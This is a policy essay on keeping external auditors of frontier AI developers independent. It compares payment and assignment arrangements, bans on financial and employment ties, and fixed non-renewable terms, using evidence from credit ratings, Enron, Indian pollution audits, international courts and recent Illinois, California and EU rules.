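Under national rules that India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued in August 2025, auditors will be assigned at random. But the rules also list audits assigned by a project's own proponent among the auditor's duties, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. They leave the amount of the fee and how it is paid to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules do not mention the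 conflict of interest that payment can create, although they forbid other ties between auditors and the companies they audit.

### Credit ratings

Credit ratings are the best-known example of the opposite arrangement. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, and investors rely on that judgement when deciding whether to buy. The issuer, the company that sells the bond, usually chooses and pays the agency.

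Credit rating agencies used to charge investors rather than bond issuers. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared.

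The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, worth roughly a tenth of a percentage point in interest, or $51,000 a year for the issuer in 1974. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. Jiang and colleagues conclude that conflicts of interest caused the increase.

I would not treat a higher rating as automatically a worse one, though.

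An issuer that hires an agency may show it confidential plans and accounts, so the agency may rate the company more highly because it knows more. Issuer-paid ratings also seem to have become better at predicting defaults, relative to investor-paid ones, after the agencies changed whom they charged. The 1974 evidence therefore gives stronger support to the claim that issuer payment raised ratings than to the claim that it made them inaccurate.

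The evidence from the years around the 2008 financial crisis looks worse for the agencies. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Griffin and Tang, which found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex bundles of debt more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side, and that the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. They also cite Strobl and Xia, who found that an issuer-paid agency's ratings differed more from an investor-paid agency's ratings of the same companies when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. The Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* adds that "ratings shopping", in which issuers look for the agency that offers the most favourable rating, may have helped to inflate ratings.

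Three agencies dominate the credit rating industry. Americans for Financial Reform (2011), a campaign group, argued that new rivals would improve ratings only if agencies competed on quality. If issuers choose the agency, agencies have a reason to compete on leniency instead. The competitive market of AI verifiers that Fathom wants could have the same problem unless someone other than the developer chooses the verifier.

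Raters also face a conflict of interest when investors pay them. An investor who already owns a bond wants it to have a high rating. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes preliminary evidence that raters favour their investor clients' interests, although the bias is smaller when the rated company's investors are more sophisticated. An AI auditor might face similar pressure from an insurer that pays for the audit and wants a reason to charge more.

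### The assignment board that never opened

After the financial crisis, the US Senate voted to stop issuers from choosing which agency first rated their structured finance products, which are securities built from pools of loans such as mortgages. Under the Franken Amendment, as it became known, to the Senate's bill of May 2010, a board would assign an agency to give each new product its initial rating. The issuer could still pay for more ratings from agencies of its choice.

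The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, was weaker. It told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study the idea and then set up an assignment system "as it determines is necessary or appropriate", which left the SEC free to do nothing if it thought no system was needed. The Senate's version was to be the default unless the SEC found a better alternative.

In December 2012, the SEC released a report that compared an assignment system with two alternatives, changing an existing programme that encourages unsolicited ratings or paying agencies in some other way, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick. The report recommended a roundtable as the next step, and the SEC held it on May 14, 2013 (SEC, *Credit Ratings Roundtable*). No assignment system followed. According to the Structured Finance Association (2021), an industry body, an SEC advisory committee looked at the idea again in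 2019 and 2020 but declined to recommend it and suggested more disclosure instead.

The Structured Finance Industry Group, whose members included issuers, investors and rating agencies, set out the industry's case against the board in a 2013 letter. The group argued that an assigned agency would need time to learn about an unfamiliar issuer, and the issuer could miss a good moment to sell. Issuers would not know in advance which agency's methods would apply, so they would have to price loans for the worst case. It also said that the board would struggle to find staff who could judge the agencies, and that investors might take an assigned rating as a government endorsement just when Congress wanted them to rely less on ratings.

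Many of the group's members had an obvious interest in keeping the existing system, and some of these costs are speculative because nobody had tried the alternative. But one of its objections is hard to dismiss. Issuers would probably keep hiring their usual agencies alongside the assigned ones, because investors knew and preferred them. Those agencies would have the same conflict of interest as before, and investors might ignore the assigned rating, leaving it as an extra cost.

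Similarly, an AI developer that receives a critical report from an assigned auditor could commission a friendlier one and promote that instead. This is less of a problem if the law gives weight only to the assigned audit, but customers and journalists may not know which audit was assigned.

### Who holds the four powers in AI audits

The arrangements now in use or under discussion for AI divide the powers in very different ways.

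| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who sets the fee | Who pays | Who can end the engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois law | Developer | Developer and auditor | Developer | Developer |
| European Commission's experts | Commission | Not stated in the rules on experts | Not stated in the rules on experts | Commission, on listed grounds |
| Proposed pooled fund | Fund | Fund, by implication | Developers, through the fund | Fund, by implication |
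| Philanthropic grant | Foundation, if the developer agrees to take part | Foundation and evaluator | Foundation | Foundation, or the developer by withdrawing cooperation |
| Government institute | Government | Government | Taxpayers | Government |

Illinois leaves the developer with the most control. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which replaced the bill's text in May, requires a large developer to "annually retain" a third party and allows the developer to pay it. The amendment bans contingent fees, so neither the payment nor its size may depend on the audit's results. This would outlaw a contract that paid $2 million for a clean report and $1 million for a critical one.

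Such a ban is useful but addresses only the crudest form of pressure. In the worked example in the previous section, the auditor expected $2 million in profit from future renewals. The Illinois clause leaves that incentive in place, because a developer can pay this year's fee in full and hire someone else next year. The clause also sets no minimum fee, so a developer could choose the cheapest bidder, as the factories in Gujarat seem to have done. The requirement that auditors follow generally accepted standards and have relevant expertise should limit this, but only if someone notices violations. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, as Latham & Watkins note, and an unwritten understanding about next year's contract would be hard to prove.

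Duflo and colleagues mention a related rule for credit rating agencies. A 2008 agreement with New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, required issuers to pay for ratings upfront. An issuer that has already paid can't withhold the fee because it dislikes the rating, but it can still take its next bond to another agency.

A ban on contingent fees should also be worded to allow paying auditors for accuracy. In the second year, auditors in Gujarat earned more if their readings matched the back-checks, whether those readings were good or bad for the plant. A contingent fee instead rewards the auditor for reaching a particular result. The Illinois clause restricts only what the developer pays, so it would not obviously prevent a regulator from offering an accuracy bonus.

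In the EU, the developer has no say in who evaluates its model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on July 20, 2026, sets out how the European Commission finds independent experts. The Commission can publish a call for expressions of interest, with selection criteria, and use the replies to build a standing list from which it can appoint people without a further procedure. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly or use the EU's ordinary procurement rules. Before appointing anyone, it must consider their links to developers, including recent contracts.

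A developer that objects to an expert can send the Commission "reasoned observations". The Commission may end the appointment if these "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the legal criteria. It may also do so if a change in circumstances casts serious doubt on the expert's independence, or if the expert fails to protect confidential information. This seems about right, because it lets the developer expose a real conflict without giving it a veto.

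The weak point is the expert's relationship with the Commission, which chooses experts from a list rather than at random. Experts who want more work may therefore try to please the official who chooses. The Commission must consider earlier appointments when it assesses an expert's independence, but the regulation does not forbid repeat appointments. The articles on experts also do not set their fees, so it is unclear whether the pay will attract people whom developers would also like to hire.

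### Pooled funds, grants and public money

In Tech Policy Press, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie propose a common fund that developers would finance but that would itself select and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this at about $10 million to $50 million for each of the top companies, which they say is similar to what large US companies pay for a financial audit. An independent non-profit would run the fund with input from industry and civil society.

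If "input" means that developers help decide which assessors qualify, they regain as a group the power they gave up individually, and they would all prefer to avoid the strictest assessors. This is a practical concern because Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to bring together the founding members and supply the first money. The formula is also flawed because two companies with equally risky models could pay very different amounts. A developer that rents its computing power has much lower capital spending than one that builds its own data centres.

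A company could also leave a voluntary fund after a bad report. A compulsory levy would prevent that, and a rule could ensure that the amount never depends on what auditors find. The rule matters because public bodies can also come to depend on fees. Mongabay India reports that permits are the biggest source of revenue for several Indian pollution boards, which gives a board a financial reason to keep approving factories. A levy on AI developers should therefore not shrink when a regulator blocks a model.

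Foundation grants remove the need for the developer's money, but they don't oblige the developer to give evaluators access. A developer can cooperate with the grant-funded evaluators it likes and ignore the others, so it keeps much of the power to choose who audits it. Philanthropy is probably most useful for work that doesn't need developers' cooperation, such as developing better tests.

Government institutes avoid this problem where the law gives them a right to examine models, but Brundage and colleagues warn that they may struggle to hire enough specialists. India turned to private environmental auditors partly because 5,671 of the 11,562 posts at its state pollution boards were vacant in 2025. The government's explanations included slow approval of hiring and a lack of suitable candidates. AI specialists can earn a great deal in industry, so a public institute could easily face a similar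 shortage. Using public money to appoint outside auditors reduces this difficulty somewhat, as long as the fee is high enough.

### Competence and speed

The most practical objection to assigning auditors is that the developer may know better than any agency who can do the job. Few people have the skills to test a frontier model, and an auditor who has never seen the company's systems will spend weeks learning them. The Structured Finance Industry Group made both points about credit ratings. A badly chosen auditor could also miss a danger that the developer's usual evaluator would have found, which would be worse than a small bias.

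An agency can deal with much of this by deciding who qualifies before it assigns anyone. The Gujarat researchers used only auditors the regulator had already certified, and more volunteered than they needed, probably because the pay was good. The results also cast doubt on whether companies choose auditors for their competence. The plants had been free to hire the best auditors, but many bought reports for less than it would have cost to take the measurements.

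The delay matters more for some audits than others. An evaluator can spend a few weeks getting to know the company during an annual audit of its safety procedures, but not during a test that must finish before a model's release. For those tests, an agency would need to assign the evaluator months ahead. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where getting to know a client is costly, as in financial auditing, and the same reasoning applies to AI audits.

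The shortage of qualified auditors is harder to solve. If only three organisations can audit a frontier developer, and one of them already works for that developer, a random draw can only choose between the other two. Even so, the draw would stop the developer from rewarding the more lenient of the two with next year's contract. But an organisation sure of its share of the work may have little reason to do it well, so the back-checks in Gujarat may have mattered as much as the random assignment.

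## Bans on financial, contractual and employment ties

Even if a public agency picks the auditor at random and fixes the fee in advance, the auditor may own shares in the developer or hope to work there. Regulators have four main ways to deal with financial, contractual, employment or family ties between auditor and developer. They can ban a tie, cap its size, require the auditor to disclose it, or impose a cooling-off period before or after the audit, when the auditor may not work for the developer.

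The choice between a ban and a waiting period depends largely on whether the auditor can get rid of the tie. Regulators tend to ban shareholdings, which people can usually sell, and to require a waiting period after a recent job, which nobody can undo. The table draws on the rules in finance and on what AI evaluators do. Practice is still unsettled for grants, computing credits and free access.

| Tie | Usual remedy | How it works |
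|---|---|---|
| Shares or options in the developer | Ban | The auditor sells them or stays off the audit |
| Consulting for the developer | Ban or cap | A ban covers work the auditor would later have to examine, and some rules cap fees for the rest |
| Research grants | Ban or disclosure | Some evaluators refuse grants from companies they evaluate |
| Computing credits | Disclosure | The auditor reports who supplies them |
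| Free model access | Disclosure | Auditors need access for their tests, but a stricter rule could forbid other uses |
| Past job at the developer | Cooling-off period | Often one year, sometimes three |
| Future job at the developer | Ban during the audit, sometimes a cooling-off period | The auditor may not negotiate for a job while auditing, or take one soon afterwards |
| Family links | Ban or disclosure | A ban usually covers a spouse's shares, and disclosure covers weaker links |

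Grants, credits and free access matter more in AI than in accounting, because testing a large model is expensive and the developer controls the model. METR does not accept funding from AI companies, or donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. It does use "significant free tokens" from developers, tokens being the pieces of text used to measure model usage. Free tokens for an evaluation are hard to object to, since the evaluator gains nothing else from them. But METR also uses them for its research and engineering, which gives developers something valuable to withdraw. METR discloses this, but paying for the tokens it uses in other work would remove the problem.

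Apollo Research, another evaluator, generally asks for a fair market price for its work, as its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains. It refuses grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and takes staff with a financial interest in an organisation off that evaluation. A fee is at least payment for a defined piece of work, unlike a grant, which the developer gives at its discretion and can decide not to repeat. But Apollo still has a reason to want the next contract, so METR's policy does more to reduce financial dependence.

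Evaluators also disagree about donations from developers' staff. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that AVERI, the institute Miles Brundage founded, has accepted donations from employees of leading AI companies. Brundage described them as people "who would like to see more accountability", which is probably true of most such donors. But many of them presumably also own shares in their employers. METR refuses such donations, so its readers don't have to guess which motive matters more.

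### Enron and the rules that followed

Many current rules in finance are a response to the collapse of Enron, a Texas energy company that filed for bankruptcy in December 2001 after keeping large debts off its books. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, including consulting. Andersen had also done much of Enron's internal auditing during the 1990s, so it had reason to defend controls it had helped run. In February 2001, when Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, they thought the fees might reach $100 million a year.

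Enron also had influence over individual auditors. Carl Bass, a member of the Andersen group that advised on accounting standards, objected to some of Enron's accounting. Enron complained about him, and Andersen took him off Enron matters in March 2001. Enron's chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, had previously worked at Andersen.

The Enron case shows a weakness in the idea that a large audit firm will protect its reputation. The $52 million Andersen received from Enron was well under 1% of its worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole had far more to lose from a scandal than from losing the client. But the partners who ran the Enron account would have suffered much more than the rest of the firm if the client had left. The case does not prove that consulting corrupts audits, because the $25 million audit fee alone gave Andersen a strong reason to keep Enron happy.

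Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, two years after the SEC had failed to separate auditing from most consulting. Section 201 forbids a listed company's auditor to provide it with eight kinds of service at the same time:

- bookkeeping
- design of financial information systems
- appraisals and valuations
- actuarial work
- internal auditing
- management or human resources work
- brokerage, investment advice and investment banking
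- legal services and expert services unrelated to the audit

The board that the Act created to oversee auditors can add services to the list. Auditors can still sell other services, such as tax advice, if the client's audit committee approves them in advance. Most of the listed services would require auditors to check their own work, make decisions for management or argue for the client. A similar list for AI auditors might stop them from writing the developer's safety framework, building the filters that block dangerous requests, or testifying for the developer in a lawsuit.

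Section 206 bars an accounting firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive or one of its top finance officers worked for that firm and took part in the company's audit during the year before the current audit began. An auditor may still take such a job, but her old firm must then give up the client, so it has a reason to discourage early moves. The rule would have made no difference in Causey's case, because he had left Andersen in 1991.

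The EU's 2014 regulation on the audits of listed companies, banks and insurers bans a similar list of services, including most tax advice, and caps fees for the rest. Once an auditor has provided permitted services to a client for three years in a row, fees for those services may not exceed 70% of the average yearly audit fee over that period. An auditor that averaged €10 million a year for the audit could earn at most €7 million from other work. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor 108% of the audit fee for other services. The cap reduces the auditor's motive to please the client but doesn't remove it, because the auditor in this example could still lose €7 million in fees for other work.

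The EU's Digital Services Act uses cooling-off periods for firms as well as people. It requires a yearly independent audit of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The auditor must not have sold the company any other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to sell any for 12 months after the audit. Without the ban on later sales, a platform could reward a lenient report with a consulting contract.

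### The evidence on consulting fees and later jobs

Studies of whether consulting fees make audits worse have produced mixed results. In 2001, US companies had to start disclosing how much they paid their auditors for other services. Using these figures, *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found that companies that paid more for other services were more likely to meet or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts, which can be a sign that managers have adjusted the accounts. They also had larger unexplained accruals. Share prices fell slightly when companies disclosed high fees, which suggests that investors thought the fees mattered.

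Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) challenged this result in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?* After allowing for each company's performance, they found no link between the fees and accruals that raised profits, the kind a lenient auditor would be most likely to let through. They also found no link between the fees and whether companies met analysts' forecasts.

Researchers who used other measures of audit quality also found little effect. In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found that, among companies in financial distress, auditors who earned more from non-audit services were no less likely to warn that a company might fail.

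*Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) examined whether the fees companies paid their auditors for other services were linked to restatements, which are corrections to accounts already published. Fees for designing financial information systems and for internal auditing had no significant link, although Sarbanes-Oxley had banned both services. Fees for a miscellaneous group of services had some link with more restatements. Companies that paid their auditors more for tax services had fewer restatements, perhaps because the auditors learned things about the company that improved the audit.

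These results weaken the case for banning every other service an auditor might sell, but they don't show that financial dependence is harmless. Companies that buy consulting from their auditors may differ from other companies in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Restatements also reveal only errors that someone later discovered. And every auditor in these studies earned an audit fee from the client, so the studies compared financially dependent auditors with somewhat less dependent ones.

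The case for banning auditors from reviewing their own work is stronger, because it doesn't depend on the size of the fee. Allowing an AI auditor to consult also has less benefit, because a law can give the auditor the knowledge it needs by guaranteeing access to documents and staff.

The evidence on later jobs is also mixed. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) found that before credit analysts went to work for companies they had rated, their ratings of those companies became more favourable relative to those of other agencies. By contrast, deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) found in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* that SEC lawyers who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher in their cases, which fits the idea that they wanted to show future employers their skill.

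A developer might similarly want to hire the evaluator who found the most flaws in its model. But the SEC lawyers mostly went to work for firms that represent accused companies, not for the companies they had pursued. An evaluator who hopes to join the developer she is auditing is placed much like the credit analysts. She may expect the developer to value discretion as well as skill, especially if her report could delay a release.

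### What the AI rules forbid

Illinois Public Act 104-0538 bars a large developer from retaining an auditor if either of them "has a financial interest in the other party", so neither can own part of the other. The ban on developers owning part of their auditors matters because an evaluation company that needs money to grow may look to the AI industry for investors.

The Act does not define "financial interest". Shares clearly count, but a research grant or computing credits may not, since neither gives the auditor a stake in the developer. It is also unclear whether a consulting contract counts, because the Act lets the developer pay the auditor "for its services" without limiting those services to the audit. Read literally, the ban could also cover an accounting firm whose pension fund owns a few shares in a large technology company. The Act sets no minimum holding, so regulators or courts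 may have to decide whether so few shares matter.

The ban also seems to apply to the audit organisation rather than to the people it sends. For individuals, the Act requires the audit report to list the personnel involved, their conflicts of interest and the auditor's procedures for managing those conflicts. An evaluation company with no stake in a developer might therefore be able to send a lead auditor who owned $1 million of the developer's shares, as long as it disclosed the holding in the report. That would be a serious gap, because people in the experiments on disclosure corrected poorly for conflicts they knew about.

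A developer's parent company could also argue that it is free to invest in the auditor, because the Act counts affiliates when adding up a developer's revenue but does not mention them in the clause on financial interests. The audit clause contains no cooling-off period. It does require audits to follow generally accepted standards and best practices, which might bring in some of the limits that accountants already follow.

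California's AB 1405 is more specific. The enacted text on CalMatters forbids an audit if the auditor has any tie, such as a financial interest or a job, that one would reasonably expect to weaken its independence. A reasonable fee for the audit does not count. The ban could cover grants, computing credits and ties through close relatives, depending on what seems reasonable in each case. The law also forbids auditors to examine a system, process or control that they materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the same company. This second ban has no time limit, so a consultancy that built a developer's safety controls in 2027 still couldn't audit them in 2035.

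The legislature weakened the employment rules before passing the bill. Earlier versions barred auditors from accepting a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The enacted law bars individuals from seeking, negotiating for or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor could therefore do the work while hoping for a job with the developer, then apply as soon as the audit ends.

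A 12-month limit on past jobs survived in a narrower form. An earlier version would have barred auditors from examining any company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final text bars an individual only if the job involved material responsibility for the subject of the audit or material participation in it. Someone who had worked on a chatbot's speech features could audit the developer's defences against theft a few months later, unless another tie disqualified her. This seems a sensible compromise, because it targets the people most likely to be judging their own work or that of their closest colleagues.

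Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead of California's list. Accounting firms therefore don't have to follow two sets of rules, but two firms auditing similar systems may face different limits.

The EU leaves more to the judgement of officials. Under Article 3 of Regulation 2026/1755, the European Commission must assess an expert's independence by considering several ties, including shared ownership, governance, management, personnel or resources, and any contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. "Resources" could plausibly include computing credits. Contracts with any provider of general-purpose models count, so the Commission would also consider an expert's work for a rival of the developer. Illinois bans only interests between the auditor and the developer it audits, although an auditor who owns shares in a rival could profit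 from a harsh report.

Experts must also declare their interests and remain independent throughout their appointment, but no past tie automatically disqualifies them. The Commission could appoint someone who had left a developer two months earlier if it judged her independent. This flexibility helps when only one or two people can do the job, but it makes the Commission's decisions harder to predict and easier to dispute.

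Article 3 does not limit the jobs experts can take afterwards. The same regulation has a reporting rule for the outside lawyers and technical experts whom a developer hires to read confidential files when the Commission is considering a fine. If one of them joins the developer or a competitor during the investigation or within three years of its end, both the adviser and the developer must promptly tell the Commission. The rule protects other companies' secrets, not independence, but the Commission could easily ask its own evaluators to report their later jobs in the same way.

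| Tie | Illinois | California, from 2029 | EU experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | Ban for the audit organisation, disclosure for individuals | Ban if they would reasonably be expected to impair independence | Commission considers shared ownership, and experts declare their interests |
| Consulting | No explicit rule | Ban on auditing one's own work, plus the general ban | Commission considers contracts over at least 12 months |
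| Past jobs | Disclosure of conflicts | 12-month ban if the job concerned the subject of the audit | Commission considers them with other contracts |
| Later jobs | No explicit rule | Ban on seeking or accepting one during the audit | No explicit rule for jobs after the appointment |

Evaluators have also begun to write rules for themselves. In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations, published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for third-party evaluations. According to Brundage and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the standard, independence requirements feature prominently in it. Evaluators' pay may not depend on their results, and they must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence.

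The forum recommends that developers and evaluators use AEF-1 as a baseline for their contracts. This could help small evaluators, which can point to a common standard instead of arguing for each clause on their own. But the standard is voluntary, so a developer that dislikes it can look for an evaluator that doesn't insist on it.

### Too few experts without ties

Brundage and colleagues warn that excluding everyone with equity could make the pool of qualified auditors too small. Many of the people who understand frontier models best learned about them at the companies that build them, and those companies often pay staff partly in shares.

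One proposal is that lead auditors should have no direct equity in the company they audit and should disclose indirect holdings, such as shares held through a fund. Other team members could keep their equity if they disclosed it. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people, recent employees of a developer could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task, without leading the audit.

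The distinction between direct and indirect holdings is reasonable because the sums at stake can differ greatly. Suppose an auditor has $200,000 in an index fund with 4% of its money in the developer's parent company. Her stake is $8,000, and a 5% fall in the parent's share price would cost her $400. A former employee with $2 million in the developer's own shares would lose $100,000 if those shares fell 5%.

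Letting other team members keep their shares is riskier. The person who runs the crucial test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may influence the findings more than the lead auditor, who might not understand the biology. A former employee could also do most of the work while someone else acted as the official lead. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, a practice that research has linked to better results in financial audits. Signing makes the lead more careful but doesn't address the shares other team members hold. Apollo's rule, which removes anyone with a financial interest from the evaluation, is safer where a replacement is available.

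Selling the shares isn't always possible either. Many frontier developers have been private companies, and former employees may have to wait for a chance to sell. A developer that controls when they can sell might be able to delay an auditor it doesn't want. The auditor could instead agree before the audit to sell later at a fixed price, so that the findings couldn't affect what she received. In many cases she would still need the developer's permission, but a law could require the developer to give it.

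Revenue caps also work badly in such a small industry. Financial rules often treat a client as a possible threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An auditor with equal fees from every client would need at least seven clients to keep each below 15%, and there may not be seven frontier developers willing to hire it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, and note that auditors could stay below it more easily by also working for other kinds of companies. A large accounting firm would easily meet the cap, but that would not guarantee its independence, since Andersen also met it.

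The most detailed plan for dealing with the shortage comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), an April response to the EU's draft rules on experts, proposes a lenient phase until August 2, 2028. During this phase, people could leave a developer and immediately start evaluating models, with no restrictions based on past ties. They would still have to give up current ties to any developer, including research funding, advisory roles and computing access arrangements.

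After that date, a conflict of interest with any developer in the previous 12 months would automatically exclude an expert. If a tie had ended between one and three years earlier, the Commission would consider it only if it was with the developer whose model the expert was to evaluate, and even then it might not disqualify her. In both phases, experts would publish their interests from the past three years and could not take a job or form other ties with any developer for 12 months after their appointment.

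Uuk compared the draft unfavourably with the rules of two other EU agencies. The European Medicines Agency restricts experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years. Its rules also cover consulting and advisory roles, even unpaid ones without a contract, and lectures that drug companies organise. The European Food Safety Authority makes experts declare their interests from the previous five years, including investments, research funding and patents or other intellectual property. Both agencies publish the declarations.

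The final EU regulation, adopted in July, requires a declaration of interest, which Uuk had found missing from the draft, but omits the automatic exclusions and the limit on later jobs. Even Uuk's stricter phase would be milder than the medicines agency's three-year rule. The difference is reasonable because universities and hospitals employ many people who can judge a drug trial, while much of the practical knowledge of frontier models is inside the companies that make them.

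But the lenient phase, as Uuk describes it, has a large flaw. An engineer could leave a developer in June and evaluate that developer's model in July. The plan could make her wait before evaluating her former employer's models but let her evaluate other companies' models immediately. That would exclude far fewer experts than a ban on ties to the whole industry. Suppose 40 people in Europe can do the work, and 25 of them have recently left one of five developers, five from each. A ban on recent ties to any developer leaves 15 people for every evaluation, while a ban on recent ties to the developer under evaluation leaves 35.

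Under the narrower ban, a former employee of a rival might bring a grudge or carry secrets from one company to another. Confidentiality rules can partly protect secrets, and a team from several backgrounds would make a grudge easier to notice. The wider ban could still apply to the person who leads the evaluation.

Uuk's current-ties rule could exclude some of the experts the EU most needs. METR already advises the European AI Office under contract, but the free tokens it receives might count as an arrangement for computing access under the rule. A sensible rule would allow the access an evaluator requires for the evaluation itself, and give evaluators time to find funding for anything else they now get free.

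The 12-month ban on later jobs could also deter experts, because someone who spent six weeks evaluating one model could not work for any developer for the next year. A ban covering only the developer she evaluated would be much easier to accept, and would still address the risk that the hope of a job there could influence her findings. If the Commission wanted the wider ban, it could pay experts for the months they couldn't work in the industry.

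## Fixed, non-renewable terms and protection from removal

An auditor who owns no shares in the developer and does not want to work there can still fear losing her post. If an official can dismiss her or decide whether she gets another term, she has a reason to avoid findings that the official would dislike. Laws can reduce this pressure by setting how long auditors serve and who can remove them.

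A fixed term is a period of office whose length the appointer sets in advance. It protects little on its own, because the appointer could still dismiss a member early or reward her compliance with a second term. Removal for cause limits early dismissal to listed grounds, such as misconduct or incapacity, and a non-renewable term rules out reappointment. Rotation, which requires a change of audit firm or lead partner after a set number of years, mainly stops auditors from growing too trusting of a long-standing client.

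A panel member is safe from pressure over both reappointment and dismissal only if her term is non-renewable and the appointing minister needs a listed reason to end it early. Suppose a member of a panel that audits AI developers is about to report that a model the government has praised is unsafe. If the minister can dismiss members at will, he can remove her immediately. If he can remove her only for cause but her term is renewable, he can wait until it ends and choose someone else without giving a reason. If her term is non-renewable but he can dismiss her at will, she has no second term to seek, but she could still lose several years' salary for displeasing him.

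### The case against reappointment

The argument for non-renewable terms runs as follows:

1. Whoever controls reappointment can keep lenient members and drop strict ones.
2. Members foresee this and soften their findings.
3. A ban on reappointment takes the reward away, so members have less reason to soften anything.

A panel member who hopes for another term has a reason to write the report the appointer wants, which is not always a lenient one. A government in a dispute with a developer, for example, might prefer a harsh report.

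The best evidence on these claims comes from international courts, most of which let judges seek another term. At the Court of Justice of the European Union, national governments appoint judges for six years and can reappoint them. *Shaping the Bench* (Hermansen and Naurin, 2023) examined all 248 occasions between 1952 and 2020 when a government could have reappointed a judge. A judge was significantly less likely to stay if the government now in power was ideologically far from the one that had appointed her. This was true even though the court keeps individual judges' votes secret.

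Appointers therefore do use the power. But the governments in this study couldn't see anyone's votes and seem to have judged people by their presumed views, so the results don't show that they punished particular rulings. An AI panel that publishes signed findings would give its appointer much more information for judging its members.

Hermansen and Naurin also found that judges who had held influential roles were more likely to keep their seats, but only when the court gave out those roles selectively. Renewal can therefore reward hard work as well as loyalty, and banning it removes an incentive to work hard.

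The European Court of Human Rights provides a test of whether members change their behaviour to win another term. Each judge sits on cases against the country that nominated her, so a judge who wanted a second term had a reason to favour that country. In 2010, a reform made terms non-renewable, even for judges already on the court. Researchers can therefore compare the same judges' behaviour before and after the reform, which helps separate the effect of the rule from the effect of choosing different people. Hermansen and Naurin cite a study by Øyvind Stiansen, who found that judges deferred significantly less to their home states after the change.

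Molbæk-Steensig's *Judicial independence and impartiality* reports a similar pattern in judges' separate opinions. After the reform, more of these opinions criticised the judge's own state and fewer defended it. The reform also lengthened terms from six years to nine, which may explain some of the change. Before 2010, judges already differed widely in how much they deferred to their states, which suggests that many didn't need the new rule to act independently.

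A ban on reappointment removes one reward, but an appointer may have others to offer. Stiansen notes in *Institutional Reform and Judicial Behaviour in the European Court of Human Rights* that governments could give loyal judges other posts instead. The drop in deference suggests that other posts did not fully replace reappointment in Strasbourg. They could do so for an AI panel, whose members would have valuable skills and many possible employers. To prevent such rewards, some of the strictest bodies combine a single term with a ban on later jobs.

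### The World Bank, the IMF and the US Comptroller General

The World Bank's Inspection Panel investigates complaints from people who believe a Bank-financed project has harmed them because the Bank broke its own policies. Under rules the Bank adopted in March 2025 (World Bank, 2025), the panel has three members of different nationalities, who each serve a single five-year term. The Bank's President nominates them, and the Executive Directors, who represent the member countries, appoint them. Only the Executive Directors can remove them, and only for cause.

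Anyone who has worked for the World Bank Group, even as a consultant, must wait two years before joining the panel, and members can never work for the Group afterwards. Members must also stay out of any case in which they have a personal interest or had significant involvement.

The weakest point is that the President, who heads the management that the panel investigates, nominates its members. Although he can't reward a lenient member with a second term or a job, he can nominate someone who is already inclined to be lenient. The rules also don't define "cause" for removal, and they make each term "subject to the continuity of the inspection function", so the Executive Directors could presumably end every member's term at once by abolishing the panel.

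A single director, rather than a panel, leads the International Monetary Fund's Independent Evaluation Office. Under the office's *Terms of Reference*, the director serves a non-renewable six-year term, which the Executive Board may extend by up to a year in exceptional circumstances, and can't join the Fund's regular staff afterwards. But the Board can end the appointment "at any time", and the document lists no grounds for doing so. The Board could therefore dismiss a director for harsh findings, even though the ban on a second term removes the incentive to be lenient to win reappointment. The director is protected from the Fund's managers, who have no power to dismiss the director themselves.

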